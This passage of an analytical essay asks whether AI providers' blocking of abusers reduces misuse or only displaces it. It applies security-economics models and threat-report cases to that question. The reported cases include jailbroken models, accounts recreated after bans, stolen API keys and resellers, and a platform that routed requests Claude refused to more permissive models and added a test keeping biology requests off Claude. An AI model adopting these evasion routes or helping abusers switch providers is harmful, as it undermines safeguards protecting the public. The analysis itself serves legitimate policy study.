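| Spending on protection | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Infections plus spending | 1.24 | 1.04 |

In the equilibrium, four owners pay for full protection against a weakness that the hub's owner could have removed alone. They spend an extra 0.67 to prevent 0.48 infections, each of which would have cost 1. The hub's owner would also be willing to protect the hub if the four neighbours were poorly protected, because the hub would then be in great danger. The network can therefore settle into either arrangement, and the waste arises when it settles into the worse one.

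(The paper's cost formula, q²(2.9 − 1.33q)/5, does not produce the equilibrium it describes. Full protection would cost an outer owner 0.314, but the owner would do better to stop at about 0.45, where the cost and the remaining risk add up to 0.291. The spending figures above use 0.16q + 0.1q² instead, which does produce both the equilibrium and the optimum. With the paper's formula, spending would be 1.28 and 0.40.)

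This result depends on full protection being fairly cheap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in any network without loops, including a star, the equilibrium has at least as many infections as the best arrangement if costs rise steeply enough towards full protection. Specifically, the cost of a little more protection, multiplied by 1 − q, must keep rising with q. AI safeguards may well meet this condition, since the last few jailbreaks are probably the hardest to stop. So the star shows that infection rates can be low while money is wasted, but it gives little reason to think that AI providers overspend. This version of the model also doesn't include anyone diverting an attack to someone else.

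### An attacker who looks first

Diversion appears in the second version, where the attacker sees everyone's protection and then chooses the probability of attacking each computer. The attacker wants as many infections as possible, but Acemoglu and colleagues penalise the attacker for concentrating on particular targets, because precise targeting takes precise knowledge of each owner's defences.

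If two computers have no link between them, there may be no stable outcome, because at least one owner always has a reason to change their level of protection. If one computer is better protected, its owner can save money by cutting back slightly, since the attacker will still choose the other. If both have the same protection, each is equally likely to be attacked, and either owner can avoid the attack entirely by buying slightly more.

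Suppose the two computers are now linked. Raising protection slightly from level q costs q/[2(1 − q)] per unit, which rises without limit as q approaches 1, and attacking a computer with probability ρ costs the attacker ρ²/24. If both owners start with equal protection and one raises it by 0.01, that owner's probability of being attacked falls by 3 percentage points and the other's rises by the same amount.

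| | Protection of each computer | Expected infections | Total spending | Infections plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, random attack | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Best for both owners | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Equilibrium, attacker who looks first | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

(The paper gives 0.66 for the protection in the last row, but its equations give about 0.71.)

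Under random attack, the owners protect themselves too little because neither considers the benefit to the other. When the attacker can see how well each computer is protected before choosing a target, each owner tries to be the less attractive target, and both protect themselves too much. Their efforts cancel out because, in equilibrium, each computer still has an even chance of being attacked. Costs are steep here, so this overspending has a different cause from the waste in the star network.

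Whether owners overprotect depends on how easily the attacker can switch targets. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in symmetric networks, under some technical conditions, owners protect themselves too much if the attacker's cost of concentrating attacks rises slowly enough. If that cost rises quickly, with a second derivative of at least 1 at an even split, owners always protect themselves too little. In the two-computer case, overprotection gives way to underprotection at a second derivative of about 0.32, and the example's value is 0.083. The abstract of the journal version, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar's *Network security and contagion* (2016), mentions overspending only for attackers who choose their targets.

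The overspending in this model wastes money but reduces infections, from 0.59 to 0.37 in the example. Diversion leaves total harm unchanged when one party protects itself and the attacker can go elsewhere, but harm falls when everybody responds by buying more protection.

### Why AI abusers might move

People who misuse AI resemble the attacker who looks at possible targets before choosing one. They can usually choose which model to use, as Zhipu's staff did after giving up on Anthropic's Fable, and opening a new account may take only a few minutes.

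Safeguards also differ a great deal. The *AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold. In it, FAR.AI warns that terrorists and others whom one model stops could "shop around" for another, though it tested only models and did not follow any abusers from one to the next.

If abusers find the weakest provider, its safeguards alone determine how much misuse succeeds. Suppose 100 abusers can choose among ten providers, nine that block 95% of misuse and one that blocks 20%. All 100 go to the weakest one, and 80 succeed. That number stays at 80 if the other nine improve to 99%, but falls to 40 if the weakest improves to 60%.

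FAR.AI concludes that every leading model needs strong safeguards. Under its proposed minimum standard, developers would make their models resist a set of known, easily found jailbreaks, using defences that other developers have already publicly described and used. In Shavell's terms, a filter at one provider mainly diverts abusers, but the same filter at every provider deters them because switching providers no longer helps.

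Open-weight models are the obvious gap in such a standard. The most pessimistic form of the displacement view holds that refusals are pointless as long as these models exist, because a blocked abuser can always switch to one. That is true only for tasks that open-weight models can do about as well as the model that refused.

Burglary also differs from AI misuse in who is harmed. A diverted burglar robs the neighbour, who then has a reason to buy an alarm, but a diverted AI abuser usually harms the same outsiders as before, and the provider that takes the abuser in may even gain a paying customer. This greatly weakens the pressure to overspend on protection. If each owner in the two-computer example bore only a tenth of the harm from an infection, they would choose a protection level of 0.22, even with an attacker who looks first, while the best level would still be 0.63. AI providers could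 therefore spend too little on safeguards overall even if one provider's blocking sends misuse to others.

Blocking might also push misuse towards smaller companies. In *Private enforcement and social efficiency*, Anderson and Bandiera (2005) show how protection bought by rich owners deflects predators onto less valuable properties. Similarly, if large AI companies can afford better safeguards, abusers may concentrate at providers with less money to spend on stopping them.

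Moving misuse to another provider can still reduce harm. *“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* disputes the common view among legal scholars that shifting crime is purely wasteful, on the ground that the law understates how badly crime hurts some victims. Shifting a crime to someone it would hurt less reduces the total harm. With AI, the victim may stay the same while the tool changes. Even if every blocked abuser moves, those who go from a very capable model to a mediocre one may do less damage.

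### Losing customers to a looser competitor

In a commercial version of the argument, a company with strict safeguards also loses business from abusers, from customers with borderline requests and from some honest customers whom its filters annoy. Hugging Face's staff, who switched to an open-weight model, belong to the last group. If the harm continues elsewhere, the company has given up this revenue without preventing the harm.

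An example with invented numbers shows when this discourages safeguards. Two providers each earn 100, including 5 from abusers and borderline customers. Strict safeguards turn those customers away and cost 2 to run. They also annoy honest customers worth another 5, who leave if the other provider is looser. A loose provider expects to lose 10 through scandals and regulation. The providers then earn the following.

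| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A: 93<br>B: 93 | A: 88<br>B: 100 |
| **A is loose** | A: 100<br>B: 88 | A: 90<br>B: 90 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each provider earns more by being loose, whatever the other does. Both are therefore loose and earn 90, although they would earn 93 if both were strict. A promise by one provider to be strict would not persuade the other to be strict too.

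The outcome changes with the penalty for being loose:

- Below 7, both providers are loose and prefer it that way.
- Between 7 and 12, they are in the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 12 and 17, exactly one of them is strict.
- Above 17, both are strict.

A penalty between 12 and 17 is enough to make only one company pay for safeguards. If all its abusers then move to the other company, there is as much misuse as before. To reduce misuse, the government would then have to set the penalty high enough to make the second company strict as well.

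*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,535 scenarios for testing how AI models advise people in strategic situations, includes a story with the same structure. The head of trust and safety at a fictional company, OrionAI, must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards while a competitor, NovaMind, makes the same choice. If only OrionAI is strict, most of the malicious and high-paying borderline users go to NovaMind, the global risk stays high, and OrionAI gets its worst result. OrionAI does best if it loosens its safeguards while NovaMind stays strict. In a similar story about election manipulation, harmful uses move to the looser company and society is "not much better off".

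These stories illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote them after Cobben and colleagues told it which game each story should represent and how to rank the outcomes. They also found that a typical risk could fit about three different games, so GPT-5.1 could perhaps have written the same rivalry as a game in which each company is happy to be strict if it expects the other to be. The OrionAI story is also inconsistent about displacement. When OrionAI is the strict company, most malicious users move to NovaMind, but when NovaMind is the strict one, its safeguards stop many of them altogether.

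Competition has not driven every company to minimal safeguards. In July 2026 tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but many for those from Google and xAI. Commercial pressure may explain some of that gap, but it clearly leaves companies room to choose stronger safeguards.

### The cost of moving

The main reply to the displacement view is that switching providers takes time and skill. An abuser may have to open a new account, pay for access and find wording that works on the next model. Someone who has built software around one model may have to rewrite part of it. Some people will decide the switch is not worth the trouble, especially if they were only mildly interested.

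Suppose 100 abusers expect gains from misuse that are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A provider blocks them all. Moving to another provider takes time and money worth 30, and an attempt there succeeds 60% of the time. Moving is therefore worthwhile only for people who stand to gain more than 50, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. Fifty people move and 30 succeed, so misuse falls by 70%. If harm is proportional to the abuser's gain, total harm falls by only 55%, because the people who move have the most to gain.

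Better safeguards at the second provider would also discourage people from trying. If attempts there succeeded only 40% of the time, moving would be worthwhile only for those who stood to gain more than 75. Twenty-five people would move, and 10 would succeed.

Burglars may move less than the simple example suggests. *The Bounty of Buffers*, a study of burglaries and alarm permits, found no sign that alarms pushed burglars to nearby houses, and found some benefit to the neighbours. This may not apply to AI misuse, because an abuser can try another model without travelling, while a burglar has to travel to another house and take a fresh risk of arrest.

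For well-organised abusers, the cost of switching providers may be too small to matter. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for the weakest model it tested costs about $58 on average. That estimate is based on using FAR.AI's own toolkit, which combines known tricks automatically, so a beginner might need far more time or give up. A criminal group that expects to steal thousands of dollars could hire someone who knows how to build a similar toolkit.

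## The view that blocking does both, and how to work out the balance

A ban can send an abuser to a competitor and still help that competitor, for instance if the investigation behind it uncovers a jailbreak that every company can then fix. Several models from security economics include both effects, with an attacker who avoids well-protected targets and damage that spreads from whichever target is hit. The parties in these models can end up with too much protection or too little, depending mainly on how strongly they are linked.

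### Sixty-four targets and one attacker

*Multidefender Security Games* starts with a case in which the targets are not linked. Each of n defenders has one target worth v and chooses the probability of protecting it, at a cost of c for certain protection. The attacker sees these probabilities and attacks the least protected target. Any defender can avoid the attack by protecting its target slightly more than the others protect theirs, so if v is at least c, protection rises until every target is fully protected. With v = 10 and c = 2, ten defenders spend a total of 20 to prevent the loss of one target worth 10, so as a group they would do better to leave every target unprotected.

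The full model adds links and lets one defender own several targets, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues gave each owner a single computer. A link is the probability that a successful attack on one target also damages a neighbouring one, from which the damage can spread further. Protection stops direct attacks but not damage that arrives along a link. Stopping an attack therefore also protects the targets it would have spread to, while deterring an attack sends the attacker to someone else.

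No formula gives the equilibrium of this larger game, so a computer search approximates it by letting each defender in turn switch to its best response. Each simulated network had 64 targets, divided among 1 to 64 owners and arranged in a grid or one of two kinds of random network.

| | A moderate number of owners | A separate owner for each target |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak links** | Close to the best level | Too much protection |
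| **Strong links** | Far too little protection | Close to the best level |

When links are weak, the best joint policy is to protect very little. On a grid where damage crosses each link 10% of the time, a single owner of all 64 targets protects none, but 64 separate owners protect them all. When links are strong, separate owners protect too little because they neglect the damage their carelessness does to others.

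The lower right cell is surprising because two errors seem to roughly cancel in very fragmented networks with strong links. An owner of several targets gains little by making one of them unattractive, because the attacker may pick another of the same owner's targets, or a neighbour from which the damage spreads back. An owner with a single target gains more by sending the attacker away. This incentive raises protection, while the contagion that owners ignore lowers it.

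In three sections of real power grids, however, fragmented ownership mostly led to too much protection even when links were fairly strong, so the layout of the links matters as well as their strength.

AI companies usually run several models, so they resemble the owners with several targets. When Zhipu's staff gave up on Anthropic's Fable, they moved to other models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. A company with several models therefore gains less from guarding only its newest one than a company with a single model gains from guarding it.

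### From too much protection to too little

*Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) presents a model with exact formulas, which makes the switch easier to follow. Each of n agents owns one confidential document. Copies spread between linked agents with some probability, so each agent ends up holding D documents on average, including its own. An attacker then tries to break into one agent and, if successful, takes everything stored there. An agent loses 1 if the attacker gets its document, even if the copy was stored with another agent.

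Each agent chooses q, the probability of repelling an attack on itself, at a cost of q²/2. The attacker sees these choices but pays a cost for concentrating on particular targets. With the attacker's cost set at its simplest value, and a network that looks the same from every agent's position, the equilibrium is

q = [(n − D)D + 1] / [(n − D)D + n]

The best level of protection for the group is D/n. If the attack is random, each agent chooses only 1/n. For five agents, the formulas give these levels.

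| Documents held by each agent (D) | Chosen under random attack | Chosen when the attacker looks first | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Under random attack, agents never protect themselves too much. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) likewise found that private spending on security is always inefficient in a network where infections spread but nobody picks targets. When the attacker looks before picking a target, agents protect themselves too much until sharing reaches about D = 3.15, and too little beyond that. At that point, slightly more than half of the other agents hold a copy of any given document.

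Diverting an attacker is worthwhile only if the attacker won't find the same document elsewhere. At D = 2, any other agent has a 25% chance of holding a copy. At D = 4 that chance is 75%, and at D = 5 every agent holds every document, so diverting the attacker achieves nothing.

The same formulas show how one agent's protection affects the others. Suppose all five agents are linked to each other and one of them protects itself slightly more than in equilibrium. Expected losses then change at the following rates per unit of extra protection.

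| | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the agent that adds protection | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Losses of the other four together | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Total losses | −0.40 | −0.80 |

At D = 2, the extra protection leaves the other four worse off, while at D = 4 all five are better off. The attacker steals fewer documents overall in both cases, but someone who looked only at the other four would call the extra protection harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

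How much defenders spend on protection matters too. *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains* (Bachrach, Draief and Goyal, 2013) models two defenders, who each have something worth 1, and an attacker who always picks the weaker defender. Without contagion, each defender spends 0.67 on average and has an expected gain of zero. If neither spent anything, each would keep 0.5. (The paper puts the best spending at 0.29 each, but this comes from a sign error, and its own theorem gives zero.) As contagion approaches certainty, average spending falls to about 0.22 and the best level rises to about 0.17, so most of the overspending disappears.

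Bachrach and colleagues conclude that governments should tax protection, whereas most models of contagion support a subsidy. Their second example is a reason for more caution. In it, two defenders can each buy zero, one or two units of protection. One unit stops half of attacks, two units stop two-thirds, and any attack that succeeds moves on to the other defender. At 0.18 per unit, both defenders buy two units, although they would be better off with one each. At 0.55 per unit, they may both buy none when one each would again be better, and a tax would make that problem worse.

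### What a link means between AI providers

In the multidefender game, a link between two AI providers would be the chance that a successful attack on one provider's model leads to harm through the other's. A jailbreak that works on both models, a stolen access key or a copied model could create a link. But a provider's filter also screens requests that use a jailbreak developed on another provider's model, and the game includes no defence of that kind.

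In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) add a deliberate attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's airline model. They also let a party that pays for protection stop some of the attacks that arrive from others, with a number between 0 and 1 giving the share that still gets through. They have in mind vaccination and computer security, where protection plausibly works against a threat from any source. For AI, suppose that half of the abusers who arrive from another provider bring a jailbreak with them, and that the new provider's filters miss a fifth of these jailbreaks. The link is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is weak by the standards of the 64-target simulations, even though jailbreaks pass between providers all the time.

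Whether protection choices are complements or substitutes depends on what the safeguard covers, as with ordinary airlines and El Al. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) shows that coverage also determines who invests in protection. Vaccines also protect against infection from neighbours, so people with many contacts get vaccinated, which is useful because they would spread the most disease. Airport security covers only an airport's own direct risk, so the least connected airports invest and the hubs do not. An AI provider's filters resemble vaccines, while its identity checks on new customers resemble airport security. If the comparison holds, the providers whose failures would spread furthest may neglect identity checks. However, attacks in this model are random, so blocking them at one provider does not send them to another.

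In de Witte and colleagues' model, parties are linked by confidential material that several of them hold. AI companies that tell each other about unpublished jailbreaks create this kind of link, because a thief who breaks into any one of them gets the whole collection. With wide sharing, as at D = 4, each company would guard the collection less well than the group would want. A customer that stores access keys for several providers exposes them in a similar way. More loosely, the shared material could represent a dangerous ability that other companies have copied into their own models, where the original provider's safeguards don't apply.

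All these games assume that the parties who pay for protection suffer the losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes nearly the opposite about a company that supplies its model to other firms. In that paper, the supplier has no legal liability for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, because it does not fully control how the firms train and use the model. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because the firms will pay for a safer model. The paper concerns accidents, and a provider whose model helped with a serious crime would probably suffer some damage to its reputation. Even so, AI providers bear much less of the harm than the defenders in these games do. The games are therefore a better guide to where blocked attacks go than to whether AI companies spend too much on blocking them.

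### Adding up the effects

None of these papers gives a way to add up the effects of one AI provider's block. The following accounting is not taken from any of them, but it needs only four quantities:

- H is the harm that the blocked abusers were doing at the first provider.
- m is the share of them who resume elsewhere, whether at another provider or on an open-weight model that they run themselves.
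- r is the harm that each of these does there, relative to before.
- s is the harm prevented elsewhere by what the block reveals, such as a jailbreak that other companies can now fix.

For simplicity, the abusers all did equal harm before the block. The changes are then

misuse elsewhere: mrH − s

total harm: −(1 − mr)H − s

If H = 100, m = 0.6 and r = 0.5, then 60% of the abusers resume and each does half as much harm as before.

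| | s = 0 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in misuse elsewhere | +30 | −10 |
| Change in total harm | −70 | −110 |

With s = 0, the block leaves the other providers worse off but still prevents most of the harm. If what the block reveals prevents another 40 units of harm, they benefit too.

The change in total harm is always the change elsewhere minus H, which leaves three possible outcomes.

| Value of mr | Misuse elsewhere | Total harm |
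|---|---|---|
| Below s/H | Falls | Falls |
| Between s/H and 1 + s/H | Rises | Falls |
| Above 1 + s/H | Rises | Rises |

Total harm rises only if mr > 1 + s/H. Since m cannot exceed 1, r must be above 1 unless s is negative. If every abuser moves and does exactly as much harm as before, and the block reveals nothing, total harm stays the same, as when a burglar robs the house next door instead. With m = 0.6, total harm rises only if r is above 1.67 when s = 0, or above 2.33 when s = 40.

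Such values are possible where nobody monitors use. Suppose a provider usually catches and bans a fraudster after ten scams. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to lose and might complete thirty. If the weaker model halves the damage of each scam, r is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Total harm falls by 10 if 60% of the abusers switch, but rises by 20 if 80% do. In a case like this, it may be better to catch abusers early on a monitored service than to drive them off it.

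s can also be negative, because an abuser may learn from a refusal which wording to avoid on the next model. If this causes 20 units of harm elsewhere, s is −20. In the first example, misuse elsewhere would then rise by 50 and total harm would fall by 50.

Blocking can reduce total harm even if attackers never give up. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel the defender monitors and one it cannot. Suppose the two channels start out equally rewarding and harm grows with the square root of effort. If monitoring halves what a given effort achieves in the first channel, the attacker moves from an even split to putting 80% of the effort into the second. Harm through the unmonitored channel rises by 26%, but total harm falls by 21%, because extra effort there achieves less and less. Nagaraj and Lee worry that the irreversible damage happens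 through the unmonitored channel. With these numbers, total harm would rise if a success there were more than about 2.6 times as harmful as one in the monitored channel.

### Where the first two views really disagree

People who say blocking protects other providers and people who say it displaces misuse are often answering different questions. When mr lies between s/H and 1 + s/H, other providers see more misuse, as supporters of the displacement view say, but the block still reduces harm overall, as their opponents say. A report that a banned group has reappeared on a competitor's model shows that m is above zero, but the ban was pointless only if the group does about as much harm there as it did before.

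There are real disagreements as well. One is whether s is larger than mrH, so that other providers benefit on balance. Another is whether mr comes close to 1, so that the block achieves little for victims. Four points of fact decide most of this:

- *Whether blocked abusers move to other AI services.* This largely determines m, which may be much higher for organised criminals than for people who were only curious.
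- *Whether a jailbreak found on one model works on others.* If it does, a blocked abuser can resume at once, which raises m and r. But news of the jailbreak is then also worth more to the other providers, which raises s, so easy transfer helps whichever side acts on it faster.
- *Whether another model can do the blocked work.* If the alternatives are much less capable, r is low for the most demanding kinds of misuse, however many people switch. For simple fraud, a mediocre model may be good enough.
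- *What providers and attackers can see of each other's protection.* Abusers who can compare safeguards will find the weakest provider sooner. Providers who cannot see what their competitors have blocked learn nothing from it, which keeps s near zero.

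## Whether blocked abusers turn up at other AI services

Some blocked abusers have resumed their misuse on another company's model, and others have returned to the same company within days. Nobody has published what share of blocked abusers do either. The evidence is individual cases, mostly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024, most recently *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026.

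Each company can read what an abuser asks its own models. It learns what the same person did elsewhere only if the abuser mentions it, the results appear in public or somebody passes on a tip. A company can therefore easily mistake someone who uses two services every day for someone who moved to the second after the first banned them.

### Several services at once

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks and saw a growing number of abusers who seemed to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives three examples. In one, a group of Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In another, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI calls Stop News had ChatGPT write instructions for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could not confirm whether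 the phishing group went ahead or which video generators the Russian operation used.

In the remaining example, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI calls this a "striking illustration of how threat actors can hop between models". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* treats the same link as a sign that the group was using both companies' tools. OpenAI disrupted the group before Anthropic exposed it, as one would expect if OpenAI's ban had sent it to Claude, but OpenAI does not say when the group started using Claude, and the group may have used both companies' tools from the beginning.

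A dating scam in Anthropic's report is a clearer case of simultaneous use. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Before anybody blocked it, the studio was also using a small model from another company to suggest replies for the people it had hired for video calls, and an image model to make the profile pictures.

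In such a case, a ban could reduce or increase misuse at the other companies. If the studio can't replace Claude, the apps may fail, which would also end the misuse of the other models. If it hands the conversations to one of its other suppliers, misuse there rises sharply. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies, which gave them a chance to act before that happened, but it does not report what the studio did next.

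Some abusers also have a model of their own. A China-based defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic banned the accounts but had no control over that model.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that when abusers spread their work over several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how the abusers use any one model, according to Axios.

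### Moves that followed a refusal

In the best-documented case, a platform that offered access to Claude sent individual sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. The platform's developer had built this fallback because customers disliked refusals. It served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request from scientists who normally reached Claude through the platform. They wanted help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity.

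Anthropic banned the accounts it could find and told the affected AI companies and governments. The developer regained access within days. The developer later changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models instead of trying Claude first, and wrote a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Meanwhile, the chikungunya work continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

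Here the refusals clearly caused the move. Switching can take an individual user almost no effort when a developer does the work once for all of a platform's customers, as happened in this case. The share of blocked activity that resumes elsewhere, *m*, may have been close to 1 for sensitive biology on this platform. The amount of harm is much less clear. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant to hurt anyone, and it does not assess how much the other models helped them.

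OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

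OpenAI found posts that matched the report. One account had published five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user also wrote that teams in one province had tried out DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese open-weight model, though OpenAI could not confirm this. This does not show that another model did the planning that ChatGPT refused to do, because the user's request already contained a six-part plan, and the 300 staff mentioned in the same reports for that province could have worked out the rest themselves. The campaign achieved very little. Most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement, and none of the videos on its YouTube channel had more than four views.

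In the case described at the start, Zhipu's staff also switched from Fable to other models because those had weaker safeguards. They used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers of the other US company's model, so most of the copying moved to that competitor.

A software developer with paying customers, a police force and a large AI company all have the resources to look for alternatives, so their cases are weak evidence of how a lone fraudster responds to a refusal.

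### Returns under new accounts

Abusers often return to the company that blocked them. OpenAI found that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, making small changes to avoid detection. In August 2026 it banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations makes sense only if the company expects people to come back.

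A single abuser can use many accounts. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who went through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake political news. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one of the pools it used to copy Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026, so the ban evidently did not stop the campaign for long.

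OpenAI first exposed the Stop News operation in October 2024 and later found it back on ChatGPT. It now made far fewer images there and wrote more text, including scripts for short news videos. Some of the videos had an AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with another company's tool. This could be partial displacement, with the operation keeping its writing at OpenAI and moving its image-making elsewhere. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign influence, also found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically after OpenAI and Meta published their reports.

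But the operators may simply have wanted video. It suits TikTok, where they had an account, and the newsreader was already appearing in January 2025. Their 50 YouTube videos drew a modest 255,000 or so views, while their main X account had 172 followers.

When banned abusers return to the first provider, the harm there resumes, whereas the previous section assumed that it stops. If 50 of 100 banned people are back after a week, the ban has stopped those 50 for only a week, and they may never appear at a competitor. A ban can then look harmless to other providers because it did little to keep abusers off the first one.

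When a banned group returns to one company's service, that company's warning can also help a second company find abuse. OpenAI noticed a Kenyan group returning after a ban and told Anthropic. Anthropic then searched its records and found a user producing batches of 50 political posts written to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. It removed the account before the general election due in 2027. Anthropic does not say whether this use of Claude began before or after OpenAI's first ban, so we can't tell whether the ban caused it.

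### Stolen keys and hidden middlemen

Unlike a paying customer, an abuser with stolen keys uses whichever AI service the keys open. When an owner cancels a key, the thief moves to the next one that works, which may belong to a customer of any provider, so the new provider's safeguards have little to do with why the thief turned up there. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them.

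There is also a market in such access. Thieves sell keys to brokers, who supply resellers, and the resellers offer cheap use of the best models until the keys run out. A ban on a reseller's account therefore affects people the provider has never identified. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated looked like a single user's but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had used it to write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour.

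Users sometimes do not know which model they are using. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but passed the requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI companies, sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

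Those requests included misuse. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing surveillance video of a particular individual, but Claude was doing the analysis. Someone counting abusers at Anthropic would have recorded this user as a new arrival, although as far as the user knew, they had never left Kimi.

### Weaker models at the same company

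Abusers' movement between one company's models should be easier to study than movement between companies, because the same investigators can see activity on both models. In Anthropic's report, abusers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company found no misuse of Fable or the still more capable Mythos apart from one case of copying. Fable and Mythos have Anthropic's strongest safeguards, so the pattern fits the idea that abusers go where protection is weaker.

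Abusers were absent from models such as Mythos mainly because they could not get access to them. The public cannot use Mythos. The Russian-speaking group that attacked some thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

Fable is open to the public, but Anthropic released it only in June 2026, and the report's period began the previous December. Several of the cases were over by June, so the people involved could not have used Fable for them, whatever its safeguards. The activist with the stolen keys operated in the spring, the dating-app figures come from April, and most of the bans in the biology cases date from May.

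Price may also matter. A studio that sends more than two million messages in two weeks has good reason to prefer a cheap model, and flirting does not require the most capable one. This reasoning applies less to users of stolen keys, who do not pay for their own usage.

Chance alone could explain finding no cases on Fable if the number of cases was small. If Fable handled 10% of all Claude use after its release, and abusers picked models in the same proportions as everyone else, the chance of finding none on Fable would be 35% with ten independent cases from that period and 0.5% with fifty. Outsiders cannot do the actual calculation because Anthropic publishes neither Fable's share of use nor the number of cases after its release.

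Stronger evidence comes from a researcher outside the US who spent several weeks in 2026 planning experiments on bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. The researcher did all of the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models, and continued on Haiku 4.5 after the company retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic says the researcher used these models because its filters block such work on stronger ones, and it describes the help the researcher received as limited and mostly clerical.

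That explanation is plausible, but it also reflects well on Anthropic's filters, and the company does not report how often the researcher tried a stronger model first. If it is right, the block moved the misuse to a weaker model without stopping it, but still reduced the danger a good deal because that model was much less useful. Zhipu's use of Opus 4.6 is the only other case in the report where Anthropic directly links the choice of a weaker Claude model to safeguards.

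### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of the people Anthropic blocks. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study classifies each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

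Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already broken into. The proportion rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this was because people were asking for more dangerous kinds of help, but say better detection may also have contributed.

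The least skilled people misusing Claude used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small difference, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). This weakens one argument, that few abusers will move to other services because most lack the ability to start again. A model that can guide a beginner through an attack can probably also help the beginner set up a different model.

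A person who loses access to Claude also may not have to learn a new tool to switch to another company's models. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting its models write and run software. Some of the DeepSeek customers whose requests ended up at Claude had been using DeepSeek's models through the same program.

The study still can't provide a value for *m*, because it describes only what people did on Claude up to the ban. It also includes only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify. This probably leaves out many people who tried something once, were refused and stopped. They are also the people least likely to look for another model.

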